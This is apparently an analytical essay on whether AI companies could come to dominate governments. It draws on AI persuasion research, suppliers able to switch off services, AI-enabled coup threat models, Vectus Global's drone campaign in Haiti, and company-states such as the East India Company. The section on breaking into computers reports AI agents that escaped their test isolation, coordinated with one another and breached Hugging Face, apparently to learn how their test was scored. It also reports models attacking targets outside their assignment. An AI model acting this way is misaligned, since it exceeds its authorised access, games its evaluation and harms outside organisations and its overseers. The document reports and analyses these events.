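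The AI won mainly by supplying more information. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced almost 300 words nearly instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. A minister who insisted on one-page briefings might therefore partly protect herself, though even a concise AI would argue about as well as a champion debater.

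The participants were members of the public who typically talked for 14 minutes and had no duty to get the answer right. Officials have more time and can consult colleagues. The AI's advantage over human persuaders fell only from 7.0 points among participants who knew less about an issue to 5.4 among those who knew more. The AI also had instructions to persuade, and an adviser without them might present the other side fairly.

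The leading companies may not be the only ones with this ability. The University of Oxford (2025) reported that an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people found developers could tune very small, widely available models to persuade as well as the largest ones. An opposition party or a watchdog could afford such a model and use it to argue with a company's AI in public, but it would still lack any information the company kept private.

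### The power to switch off a service

A government that depends on a company to run a service also depends on the company's willingness to continue. The best-known example is Musk's refusal to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea during a Ukrainian attack. He said that activating it would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk at first said he had ordered existing coverage turned off, but Isaacson accepted Musk's correction that there had been none to turn off.

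In July 2025 Reuters reported a different incident, from the autumn of 2022. According to its sources, Musk ordered a shutdown that disconnected at least a hundred terminals while Ukrainian forces were advancing in the Kherson region. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Whichever account is true, Ukraine had no means of overruling him. The Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine in 2023, which gave governments a firmer claim to the service than they had when they relied on goodwill.

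Disputes over software accounts have been harder to interpret. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged that the sanctioned official had been disconnected. It also said it had been in contact with the court throughout. The two reports could both be true, because Khan could have lost his email while the court kept its service. Later that year, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative.

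The US government applied the pressure in Khan's case, so the episode is better evidence of its power over foreign institutions than of Microsoft's. A country that runs its administration on American AI could have to answer to the company, the American president, or both.

In September 2025, Microsoft made its own decision to disable some cloud and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, and Microsoft said its terms did not allow mass surveillance of civilians. According to the newspaper, the unit had already moved the data elsewhere, so withdrawing the services apparently could not stop the surveillance.

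A threat to switch off a service works only if the government would need the service back before a substitute could be found. An army in the middle of an attack cannot wait a day for communications, and in 2022 no other company could have replaced Starlink within a year. A department that lost Gemini could return to writing rules by hand, at least while it still employed people who knew how.

### Contractors and the choice of supplier

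Governments relied on contractors long before AI, and they have mostly remained in charge. The US federal government spends roughly $750 billion a year on contracts. Lockheed Martin builds the country's main fighter aircraft and lobbies for them, but it does not decide US foreign policy. Any argument that governments will lose control to AI suppliers has to explain why those suppliers would be different.

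Officials can test an aircraft by flying it, but judging advice takes much of the same expertise as giving it. Contractors also have employees, who can object to their work or report it. In 2018 Google's staff pressed the company to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, as Reis (2025) recalls in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*. If AI did nearly all of a supplier's work, few employees would be left to protest.

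Project Maven also supports the opposite view, that governments can replace a supplier. The Pentagon gave the work to other companies, including Palantir, and the programme grew. Switching should be even easier today because rival models are only weeks or months apart in ability, and the Pentagon did turn to other suppliers in 2026 after a dispute with Anthropic over the military use of Claude. But it is harder to replace a system that stores an agency's records, runs its procedures and connects to dozens of other systems.

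But a minister who switches from one company's AI to another's still judges only 5% of decisions herself, and the new company acquires the real authority that the old one had. Competition might bring the advice closer to what she wants, since a supplier that served her badly could lose the contract, but only if she can recognise bad advice. She could buy from two companies and investigate wherever their systems gave different advice. This would reveal a bias in favour of one company, but not a bias that both systems shared, such as one against a tax on AI.

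To keep real authority, the government would need its own people or AI systems to check the advice and take over the work if necessary. These cost money every year and may seem wasteful as long as the supplier performs well. Reis argues that states often prefer relying on powerful companies to constraining them, because the companies add to national power. A government that fears falling behind a rival will find it hard to justify paying staff to repeat work that a company's AI already does faster.

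## Privately held automated force

A government that can no longer check its AI advisers can still send the police to a company that defies it. If the company refuses to pay a tax or open its records, officers can enter the building, take the computers and arrest the directors. A company that ruled from behind a parliament would therefore be much safer if it had its own weapons or could switch off the state's.

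In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. In his account, others may use force only as far as the state allows. An armed bank guard does not threaten the monopoly, and neither does a contractor that fights for a government under licence. The monopoly fails when the government can no longer withdraw its permission, even if the contract says that it can.

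### Why force has needed many people

Anyone who wanted to seize or defend a state has had to persuade other people to fight. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly and avoided using force. Within three hours, 190 Assembly members had got inside and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the quick end of martial law partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

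Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* that automation would remove this check. They write that mature democracies rarely experience even attempted coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots that fully replaced soldiers would have whatever loyalties their designers gave them.

A plot with fewer participants is much easier to keep secret. As a rough illustration, suppose a plot needs 500 people, and each has a 99.5% chance of keeping the secret and following orders. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them fails is 0.995^500, or about 8%. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is about 97.5%. Real plotters influence one another, so the true difference could be smaller, though still large.

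A company could supply military robots with a secret loyalty to it, hack robots that others had supplied, or build its own. A head of state's power to demand robots that obey him alone would not help a company. Secret loyalties and hacking both require an army that has already automated on a large scale, and Forethought considers today's armed forces too little automated for hacking alone to achieve a coup. Hacking would become easier if one company's AI had designed most of an army's systems, because those systems might share the same weaknesses.

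Building a private army today takes many people a long time, which makes it visible. In one of Forethought's examples, a company automates its research, replaces all its employees and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, and no employees are left to warn anyone.

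### How small a force might be enough

Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers. In May 1961 Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea with about 3,500, out of an army of roughly 600,000. But small coups often fail. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), counted 457 coup attempts, and about half succeeded. In 2016 Turkish plotters had more than 8,000 soldiers, with tanks and fighter aircraft, and lost within a day.

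A coup's outcome depends more on what the rest of the army does than on how many battalions the plotters have. Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana for *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that officers mostly want to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters succeed by making their victory look certain, which is why they try to seize the radio station. Park's soldiers won without defeating the other 600,000, most of whom stayed out of it. In Turkey, the coup stopped looking certain to succeed after the president appeared on television by video call and asked people to go out into the streets.

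A company would find it harder than Park did to make soldiers stand aside. Park was a general, and officers who might accept another officer as ruler could well resist a chief executive with robots. If a tenth of an army of a million resisted, the company would have to defeat 100,000 trained soldiers. Its machines would have some advantages, since they would fire on crowds and keep fighting when defeat looked likely. Forethought's suggestion is therefore plausible for a force that is hidden inside the state's own army or has far better technology, but weak for a private fleet of ordinary drones.

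A company needs less force to rule behind a working parliament than to stage a coup, because it only has to make officials doubt that they could enforce the law against it. But this works only if officials know about its weapons, and a company that revealed them early would give the government a strong reason to seize them while it still could.

### What a company gains from a weapon

A company's power over a weapon depends on whether it supplies, operates or owns it, or can disable it.

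| The company | Example | What it could do against the government's wishes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the weapon | Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter | Delay spare parts and software updates | The air force has the aircraft and the pilots |
| Operates it | Vectus Global's drones in Haiti | Refuse missions or choose targets badly | The government can end the contract |
| Owns it and sells a service | SpaceX's reported missile-tracking offer | Raise the price or end the service | The government can seize the equipment |
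| Can disable it | Starlink terminals | Stop an operation at a critical moment | The company cannot order an attack |

A company that can only disable the state's weapons can stop the state from using force but can't use force itself. That might still be enough in this scenario, because police who depended on the company's drones could hardly use them to raid it. A supplier may also have more influence than a buyer expects. In March 2025, European governments worried that their F-35s contained an American "kill switch". The Pentagon denied it, but the aircraft do depend on American software and parts.

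In *Musk's SpaceX is frontrunner to build Trump's Golden Dome missile shield* (2025), Reuters reported that SpaceX had proposed owning part of Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield for the United States, and charging the government a subscription for access. Anonymous sources said the arrangement could speed up the work by avoiding some procurement rules, but that some Pentagon officials feared losing control over the system's development and price. Musk wrote that the report was "not true" but did not say which part. SpaceX has since acquired the AI developer xAI.

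The reported offer also covered only part of missile defence, the 400 to more than 1,000 satellites that would detect and track missiles. Reuters' sources did not expect SpaceX to arm the separate fleet of about 200 attack satellites. But interceptors are of little use without tracking, and no government could replace hundreds of satellites during a crisis. Reuters reported that people had discussed such an arrangement, but did not report that the government had agreed to one.

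### Vectus Global in Haiti

In Haiti, a private company already does much of the government's fighting. Gangs control large parts of the country, and in early 2025 the transitional government hired Vectus Global to help fight them. Erik Prince, who founded the military contractor Blackwater, heads Vectus. The company's first operation took place on 1 March 2025, according to a UN report quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026).

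People still pilot these drones. Each pilot wears a closed headset that shows the view from the drone until the drone explodes, as Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026) describes. Nearly 200 foreign contractors work with Haitian police in what Haitians call the Task Force. The force in Haiti is therefore private but not yet automated, and any of those contractors could refuse an order or tell a journalist about it.

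The government has kept the contract confidential. An official said one year cost $50 million (Miami Herald, *Haiti wants to hire private firm to collect border taxes*). Fondasyon Je Klere, a Haitian human rights group, later put the price at $52 million and said the contract would expire in March 2026 (Haitian Truth, *Haitian PM slammed for signing millions in foreign contracts that ‘undermine sovereignty’*). Vectus was still fighting that autumn. Prince would not disclose his annual fee when interviewed for *Inside Erik Prince’s secretive operation taking on Haiti’s gangs* (Paton Walsh and Hu, 2026).

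Prince also said in August 2025 that he had a ten-year agreement for Vectus to help design and run a system for taxing imports from the Dominican Republic (TRT Español, *Empresa de Erik Prince, fundador de Blackwater, firma acuerdo*). A Haitian official told the Miami Herald that no such contract had been signed, and Vectus spoke only of advising on revenue collection. The same month, *Details Revealed on Erik Prince’s Proposed Customs and Border Modernization Contract* (Alphonse, 2025) described a draft agreement with another company, Evergreen Trading System. In February 2026 Haiti's audit court approved a ten-year, $543 million contract with Evergreen and a partner, according to Infobae's *El gobierno de Haití acuerda inversión para reforzar frontera con República Dominicana* (2026). The contract covers drones, helicopters, scanners and higher customs revenue.

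Accounts of the payment differ. Paton Walsh and Hu reported that Prince's income would include 10% of any new customs revenue. Fondasyon Je Klere, which linked Evergreen to Vectus, said that Evergreen and its partner would get 20% of customs revenue above $458 million for three years and 15% for the next seven. If revenue rose from $458 million to $658 million, 10% of the increase would be $20 million and 20% would be $40 million. The Haitian Times reported on the group's figures but had not verified them.

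This arrangement could give one businessman a stake in both the government's fighting and its most reliable source of revenue. Ackerson notes in *Haiti's Vectus Gamble* that it goes well beyond an ordinary security contract. It also resembles, on a small scale, the East India Company, which paid for its army partly from taxes. Haiti has escaped such a contract before, when President Jovenel Moïse cancelled a border deal with an Israeli firm soon after taking office, although $10 million had already gone into the project. A future president might hesitate to cancel this one if the same people were also keeping gangs out of the capital.

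Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé has formal authority over the drone campaign, but his government has not made clear who chooses the targets or authorises each strike. He created the Task Force, which operates outside the normal oversight of the national police, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*. Robles (2025) reported in *Drone Explosion in Haiti Kills 2 SWAT Members and Injures 6 Others* that a unit of police, soldiers and others under the prime minister's office operated the drones, with Prince as a key adviser. According to Il Post, the foreign contractors did the bombing themselves. Amnesty International, in *Haiti*, asked the authorities to explain who operated the drones and under what law.

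The US government also has some formal authority. The State Department licensed Vectus (JURIST, *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*) and could presumably revoke the licence. But a State Department official told Reuters that the United States had no oversight of the company's operations. A Pentagon adviser nevertheless announced closer cooperation at a congressional hearing in July 2026 and called the Task Force "a tremendous partner" (The Straits Times, *US officials see closer ties with Trump ally Prince's security firm*).

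### Counting the dead

Using attacks reported by organisations working in Haiti, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 drone operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. At least 60 of the dead, including 17 children, were reportedly not members of criminal groups. The UN human rights office also recorded 60 such deaths over almost the same period, but counted 13 children among them.

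Each drone probably killed far fewer than nine people on average. Il Post took these figures to mean almost nine deaths per drone, compared with about one in Ukraine, but one operation can involve several drones. Paton Walsh and Hu reported more than 2,000 strikes by October 2026, far too many to be operations of the kind that Human Rights Watch counted.

Later figures mostly concern civilians. From January to March 2026, drones killed or injured 69 people whom the UN did not consider gang members (Common Dreams, *Rep. Castro Urges Oversight of Erik Prince’s ‘Drone War’ in Haiti*). Small Wars Journal mistakenly reported that a single attack killed all 69. For July to September, the UN reported at least four deaths and ten injuries from explosive drones, apparently counting only people outside the gangs (Radio Télévision Caraibes, *Plus de 1 100 morts en Haïti en trois mois, selon l'ONU*).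 Security operations of all kinds killed at least 514 people in those months (Infobae, *La violencia de las pandillas dejó más de 4,500 muertos en Haití*, 2026).

CNN added up the UN's reports and found that drones had killed 85 civilians by October (Paton Walsh and Hu). The true number could be higher, because some deaths go unreported and some of the dead whom officials call gang members, none of whom were tried, may have been civilians. It will also become harder to tell who is responsible for a death, because soldiers from El Salvador arrived in late October with their own explosive drones.

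The campaign has helped the government without giving it control of the country. The UN said in September 2026 that security operations had helped stop the gangs from expanding in the capital. But gang members had returned to some neighbourhoods, and the government had postponed elections indefinitely. Police still have to patrol neighbourhoods after drone strikes, and Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026) quotes the UN's representative calling for a stronger state presence in recovered areas.

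The case of Vectus in Haiti shows that a small company can quickly become important to a government that lacks other means of fighting. Vectus did not make the Haitian state weak, and Haiti has no elected parliament for a company to rule behind. The case is much weaker evidence about whether a company could defy a government with a working army.

### Breaking into computers

No frontier AI company is known to own armed drones, but several have AI that can break into computer systems. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to receive this rating. OpenAI, rather than a government, chose to make the public version refuse advanced cyber requests and to give only a small group of testers access to the full capability.

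In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without its permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

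Anthropic reported similar failures. Its models breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites, and members of Congress and regulators began to investigate the industry.

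These intrusions show that AI agents can get into the systems of real organisations, including a large technology company. They are poor evidence that a company could use such agents to dominate a state, because nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic ordered the attacks, and an executive planning to defy a government would want agents that follow orders.

Tests suggest the underlying capability is still growing. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

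Cyber capability might let a company read officials' messages, interrupt payments or disable weapons, but the company could not use it to arrest anyone or guard a building. Governments can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, if companies give them access to good enough models. A company that could secretly disrupt a tax authority would be a more realistic danger today than one that could take over an army by hacking.

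Some American politicians want to license private attacks. US law generally forbids companies from breaking into other people's computers, even to retaliate. In 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced the Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, which would let the president commission private operators to act against foreign cybercriminals. The bill would revive letters of marque, which governments once used to authorise private ships to capture enemy vessels. The US Constitution still lets Congress grant them, although the main European powers renounced the practice in 1856.

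Such a licence would fit Weber's definition, because the state would decide who could attack whom. Operators would also have to post a bond, which they could lose if they broke the terms. But the companies with the strongest AI would be the obvious candidates for a licence, and a government with weaker AI might not know what the companies' agents had done abroad, leaving it with formal but little real authority over the attacks.

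### Wagner's day-long mutiny

A private army can turn on a powerful state, as Russia's Wagner Group did in June 2023. Wagner had fought for Russia in Ukraine, but its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, was feuding with the defence ministry. That month the ministry ordered volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. On the night of 23 June, Prigozhin sent his men into Russia.

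By morning they held the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, a city of about a million people, almost without a fight. Another column drove towards Moscow and shot down several Russian aircraft on the way. Prigozhin claimed to have 25,000 men, while British intelligence put the number at 8,000, according to The Telegraph. He said his men came within 200 kilometres of Moscow before he called off the march that evening, in a deal brokered by the president of Belarus. He died in a plane crash two months later, and the state took over or disbanded most of what he had built.

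The mutiny partly supports Forethought's argument about small forces. A few thousand men got a long way because most Russian soldiers did not try to stop them. But those soldiers did not join them either, and no senior figure publicly took Prigozhin's side. Wagner also depended on the government it was fighting. President Putin said the state had paid it 86 billion roubles, about $1 billion, in the year to May 2023, and Prigozhin had complained for months that the ministry was withholding ammunition.

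The Telegraph reported, again citing British intelligence, that Russian security services had threatened the families of Wagner's leaders. Automation would have removed this option for Putin, because robots have no families to threaten. They also would not switch sides for better treatment. However, if a plot needed only a few executives, the police would have only a few people to find and could arrest them far more easily than an army. The company would have to protect these executives or set up its machines to continue without them.

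### What the law covers

Most international law on private fighters concerns people. A 1989 UN convention defines a mercenary as a person who meets several conditions, including a desire for private gain, so a robot cannot be one. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the convention. The Montreux Document (2008) sets out what states should do when they hire military companies, but it creates no new legal duties. Under general international law, a state is responsible for the acts of contractors that it directs or controls. Haiti therefore cannot avoid responsibility for drone strikes by arguing that a company carried them out.

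National laws place stricter limits on what a company may own. In the United States, flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached requires permission from the Federal Aviation Administration. Other federal laws restrict explosives and machine guns, and every state has some law against private armies, one of which the Supreme Court upheld in 1886. A company could not lawfully assemble an armed drone fleet in California for its own use, though a weapons maker may hold large numbers of drones while producing them for the government. The maximum civil penalty under the drone rule is $25,000, which is too small to deter a rich company, but the prospect of a police raid could.

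Rules on military AI usually apply to governments. A Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each attack, and it does not govern a company's private use of force. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

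Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons. The current expert group had a mandate to finish its work by the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Its draft text would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restrict others. The talks require consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The General Assembly needs only a majority, and in November 2025 one of its committees voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging progress. The United States and Russia were among those who voted against it.

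Even a strong treaty would not address much of this danger. The laws of war apply to armed conflict, but a company could use drones in its own country, in peacetime, to keep inspectors away from a data centre. Governments would need domestic laws against that and enough reliable force to uphold them.

### What states still hold

States remain far stronger than any AI company. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty, hundreds of bases and roughly 3,700 nuclear warheads. A data centre is a large building that cannot be moved or hidden, and it needs constant electricity. If an American AI company openly defied a court today, officials could cut off its power and send in the police.

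Nuclear weapons would help a government against a rebellious company less than their destructive power suggests, because no sane government would use one in its own suburbs. They are more useful against foreign states, including one that tried to protect such a company. Ordinary soldiers and police matter much more at home, because they can occupy buildings, guard prisoners and control a crowd without killing people, which a fleet of explosive drones cannot do.

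Supply chains also favour states, at least for now. A private army would need explosives, chips, spare parts and somewhere to test its weapons, and large purchases might attract attention. But drones need fewer specialised factories than tanks or aircraft. Ukraine made more than two million in 2024, many in small workshops with civilian parts. The manufacturers had government money and military explosives, and they didn't have to hide their work from the police. A company with a vast robot workforce could copy this production more easily than it could replace the government's support.

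All of these advantages depend on the state's forces continuing to obey it. If armies replaced most soldiers with machines that companies designed, repaired and updated, the state could own every weapon and base and still be unable to use them against those companies. An inventory of weapons would not reveal this, so it would be more useful to know how long the army could fight after its suppliers cut it off, and whether any of its own people could tell if the machines had stopped obeying orders.

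## Companies that once governed, and how states took power back

For much of the last four decades of the eighteenth century, the English East India Company controlled the army and taxes of Bengal, one of the richest regions in the world, while the region's legal rulers kept their titles. The company had begun in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal monopoly on trade with Asia. It became the most powerful *company-state*, a chartered company that governed territory, collected taxes and waged war. Britain took this power away over 85 years, and Bengal's own rulers never got it back.

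### A ceremonial government in Bengal

The Mughal emperor was Bengal's formal sovereign, and a governor called the nawab ruled it for him. The Company's troops defeated one nawab at Plassey in 1757. In October 1764, at Buxar, they beat the combined forces of the emperor, another nawab of Bengal and the ruler of neighbouring Awadh. In August 1765, ten months after his defeat, Emperor Shah Alam II gave the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect revenue in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. According to *Micro-history Lost in a Global Narrative*, he granted it as a "free gift".

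The nawab's government was ceremonial by all four tests. The online history *British India* explains that he kept control of the courts but had no army, and could get the money to raise one only from the Company. The Company cut his annual allowance from about 5.4 million rupees in 1765 to 1.6 million by 1772. He could not tax the Company, because it collected the taxes, and he could not enforce a law against it or hire anyone else to do its work.

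Robert Clive, the Company's governor, intended this arrangement. "We must indeed become the Nabobs ourselves in Fact, if not in Name," he wrote in 1765. The political scientist Swati Srivastava quotes his letter in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), for which she studied the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's directors and shareholders. She reports that Clive wanted to keep a nawab partly because the Company would lose revenue if other Europeans refused to recognise it as Bengal's ruler.

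The arrangement separated power from responsibility. When a famine in 1769 and 1770 killed at least a million people and perhaps far more, the Company went on collecting revenue, while the nawab, who was supposed to look after the population, had little money for relief. Washbrook writes in *Bengal, acquisition of* that by 1773 Warren Hastings, a later governor, had removed the nawab's last powers and taken over the whole administration. The emperor's ceremonial role lasted much longer, and the Company kept a Mughal emperor's name on its coins until 1835.

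### Soldiers, revenue and votes in Parliament

In 1769 Clive told the House of Commons that the East India Company had 50,000 soldiers, 20 million subjects and an income of between five and six million pounds a year. The British government's revenue was then about £11 million. Clive had reasons to exaggerate, and Srivastava elsewhere puts the number of Bengalis the Company taxed at only 10 million. Wars and administration consumed most of the money. But the Company kept growing, and by 1800 its forces outnumbered Britain's army.

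The East India Company's shares gave it influence in London. Historians estimate that roughly a quarter of MPs owned some around 1770, and men who had made fortunes in India bought seats in the Commons. Anyone with £500 of stock could vote in the General Court, the shareholders' meeting. Bowen's *The 'Little Parliament'* calls it the ultimate sovereign body within the Company. Rich investors and politicians who wanted to influence the Company divided stock among friends to get more votes.

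An MP with shares was not necessarily a reliable supporter, however. In January 1831, The Spectator sorted MPs by their connections to the Company and other interests, and warned that many belonged to several groups with conflicting interests.

### How Parliament recovered control

Parliament began by asking the East India Company for a share of its money. In 1767 the Company agreed to pay the state £400,000 a year, and ministers left open who owned Bengal. The payments gave the government a reason to protect the Company's income, but within a few years the Company could no longer afford them.

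The Company was already short of cash because of wars, corruption and lost tea sales in America when a banking crisis spread across Europe in 1772. It needed a loan of about £1.5 million, which only the government would provide. In exchange, it had to recognise the British state's ultimate authority over its Indian territories, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*. The directors had said they would rather refuse the money than accept the conditions, but they had no other way to pay the Company's debts.

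The next attempt at reform came in 1783, when Charles James Fox's ministry introduced a bill to put the Company under commissioners chosen by Parliament. The Company campaigned against the bill. George III, who detested Fox, had it defeated in the House of Lords and dismissed the ministry. William Pitt, the new prime minister, negotiated his own version with the Company before introducing it. His India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control to direct the Company's policies but let the directors go on nominating officials, a valuable privilege because they could give the posts to relatives and friends. This system lasted without fundamental change until 1858, according to *The East India Company “Interest” and the English Government, 1783-4* (1937).

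| Act | What Parliament gained | What the Company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Recognition of its ultimate authority; a governor-general over all the territories | Daily government and its trade monopoly |
| 1784 | Power to direct policy through the Board of Control | Nomination of officials and its trade monopoly |
| 1813 | An end to the monopoly on most trade with India | The tea trade and all trade with China |
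| 1833 | An end to the Company's remaining trade | The administration of India and a guaranteed dividend |
| 1858 | The government of India and the Company's army | The dividend, until 1874 |

Parliament's new powers were hard to use from London. The 1784 act forbade the Company to pursue conquest, but an exchange of letters with India took about ten months, long enough for a governor to start a war and negotiate the peace. Removing a governor was also hard. When Parliament asked the Company to dismiss Hastings in 1782, the directors agreed in August but changed their minds in October after shareholders objected, arguing that they could not replace him in the middle of a war. Parliament later impeached him, but the House of Lords acquitted him in 1795 after a seven-year trial. As late as 1844, the directors recalled a governor-general, Lord Ellenborough, against the cabinet's wishes.

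Other businesses did much to end the monopoly. Merchants in Liverpool, Glasgow and other ports petitioned Parliament to let them trade with India. Before Parliament renewed the charter in 1813, MPs questioned the Company's accounts and even the legality of its dividends, as IANS's *A Company in crisis* describes. In 1833 Parliament took away the rest of the Company's trade but guaranteed shareholders 10.5% a year out of Indian taxes. Their income no longer depended on the Company's success, so they had much less reason to fight the next reform.

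In May 1857, Indian soldiers in the Company's Bengal army mutinied, and the revolt spread across northern India. The rebels went to Delhi and made the emperor, Bahadur Shah, their leader. He had no army or revenue of his own, but his title helped unite people who wanted the Company gone. British forces crushed the rebellion and exiled him to Burma. In August 1858 Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown.

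### Why states created company-states and then abolished them

The historian Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the Company had been a political body since the seventeenth century, and did not become a ruler by accident after Plassey, as older histories suggested. In 1689, for example, its directors wrote that revenue "must make us a nation in India". Srivastava thinks its ambitions grew after it conquered Bengal. Until then, it had treated its powers as a grant from the Crown, but it came to claim them as its own right, which alarmed politicians in London. Part of her evidence is that the directors defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" in 1698 but only their rights in 1772. Their 1783 petition, which she also quotes, mentions privileges again, so the change in wording may not mean much.

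European rulers had given companies such powers because they wanted overseas trade and territory but lacked the money and officials to get them. Phillips and Sharman (2020) write in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* that companies could raise capital for decades at a time, pay for their own protection and give distant employees a stake in the profits. They argue that company-states declined when large territories became too expensive to govern at a profit, and when states could run empires themselves with salaried officials and stronger forces.

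The Dutch East India Company is an example of the first problem. In the seventeenth century it had the most powerful navy between East Africa and the Americas, and it eventually ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands. But for most of the eighteenth century its territories cost more to administer than its trade earned. By 1800 it was bankrupt, and the Dutch state later built a colonial empire from its possessions.

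Janice Thomson gives more weight to the trouble that private forces caused. In *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994), she argues that states licensed these forces to gain wealth and power without taking responsibility, then outlawed them after they dragged their home governments into unwanted conflicts. Cecil Rhodes founded the British South Africa Company in 1889 to colonise what are now Zimbabwe and Zambia. It caused this kind of trouble at the end of 1895, when its administrator led a failed armed raid on the Transvaal, an independent republic. The embarrassed British government took control of the company's armed police but let the company keep governing until 1923 in the south and 1924 in the north. Shareholders received no dividend while it governed, though the company kept its mineral rights in Zambia until 1964.

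The raid suggests that embarrassment alone was not enough to end company rule. Britain put up with the company for almost three more decades because governing the territory directly would have cost money. Phillips and Sharman's explanation therefore seems more useful for judging what a government would do about an AI company, since a government with no substitute for the company might keep it even after being badly harmed by it.

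### United Fruit in Guatemala

Companies without a charter to rule have also dominated governments. In the early 1950s the American banana company United Fruit was Guatemala's largest landowner and controlled its main railway and Caribbean port. In 1952 President Jacobo Árbenz began to redistribute unused farmland. His government offered United Fruit about $627,000 for one large piece of its land, based on the value the company had declared for tax. The US State Department demanded nearly $16 million on the company's behalf. In June 1954 a force backed by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) overthrew Árbenz, and his successor returned the land.

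Historians disagree about how much the company's lobbying contributed to the coup. Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer treated it as central in *Bitter Fruit* (1982), while Piero Gleijeses argued in *Shattered Hope* (1991) that Washington's fear of communism mattered more. Either way, United Fruit could not control the American government. Less than a week after Árbenz resigned, the US Justice Department sued the company for monopolising the banana trade, and in 1958 it agreed to give up part of its business.

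### Próspera and the Honduran courts

Honduras, where United Fruit also operated, has spent the past decade in a dispute over a private city. Próspera, on the island of Roatán, belongs to a Delaware-registered company whose investors include Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to la diaria's *Próspera*. The city operated under a 2013 law that let special zones have their own taxes, courts and security.

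The Honduran Supreme Court had rejected an earlier version of these zones in October 2012. Two months later Congress dismissed four of the judges. *Torna l’offensiva per privatizzare intere porzioni del Paese*, an article on the activist website PeaceLink, presents the dismissals as a reprisal. The judges had also struck down a police reform law, so the zones may not have been the only reason.

After a change of government, Honduras's Congress repealed the zones' legal basis in 2022. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled the zones unconstitutional and decided by eight votes to seven that they had been void from the start, according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*. La Prensa's *El futuro de las Zedes sigue pendiente de una solución legal* reports that two years later their companies were still operating, but without the legal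 regime that had attracted them.

Próspera also took Honduras to international arbitration. It first claimed $10.7 billion and later reduced this to about $1.6 billion, La Prensa reported in *El costo de la incertidumbre*. Honduras left the World Bank's arbitration centre in 2024, partly because of such cases, but a new government reversed that decision in July 2026. The country's lawyers for the Próspera case will cost only $150,000 in 2026, down from $840,000 the year before, according to La Prensa's *PGR reduce en 68% los pagos a bufetes internacionales durante 2026* (2026).

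On 21 September 2026, Honduras's legal office filed a criminal complaint against two people linked to Próspera, accusing them of treason and usurping public functions. Próspera said it was not a party to the complaint. The next day it proposed talks and promised to attract more than $1 billion of investment if it reached an agreement with the government (El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026)). The head of the legal office said he had to enforce the court's ruling but was willing to listen. Honduras has won in its own courts, but the cost of winning is not yet known.

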